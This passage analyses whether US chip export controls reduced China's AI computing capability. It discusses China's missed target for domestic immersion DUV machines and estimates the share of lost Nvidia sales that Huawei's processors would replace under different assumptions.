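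China's progress against its own targets doesn't show whether the controls reduced its capability either. In 2015, its government set a target of making immersion DUV machines at home before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China missed that date, which is consistent with the controls having either slowed Chinese toolmakers or spurred them on.

The share of lost Nvidia sales that Huawei replaces depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without controls, which is unknown. Suppose they would have bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 would then replace 38 per cent of the loss. If they would have bought a quarter, or 5.8 million, Huawei would replace 15 per cent. Both percentages assume that Huawei would have made no AI processors without the controls. That is certainly wrong, since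 it was already designing them before 2020, and every processor it would have made anyway lowers the share replaced. The controls could also have reduced China's total computing power while increasing the number of chips it makes itself, so whether they succeeded could depend on which of the two is measured.
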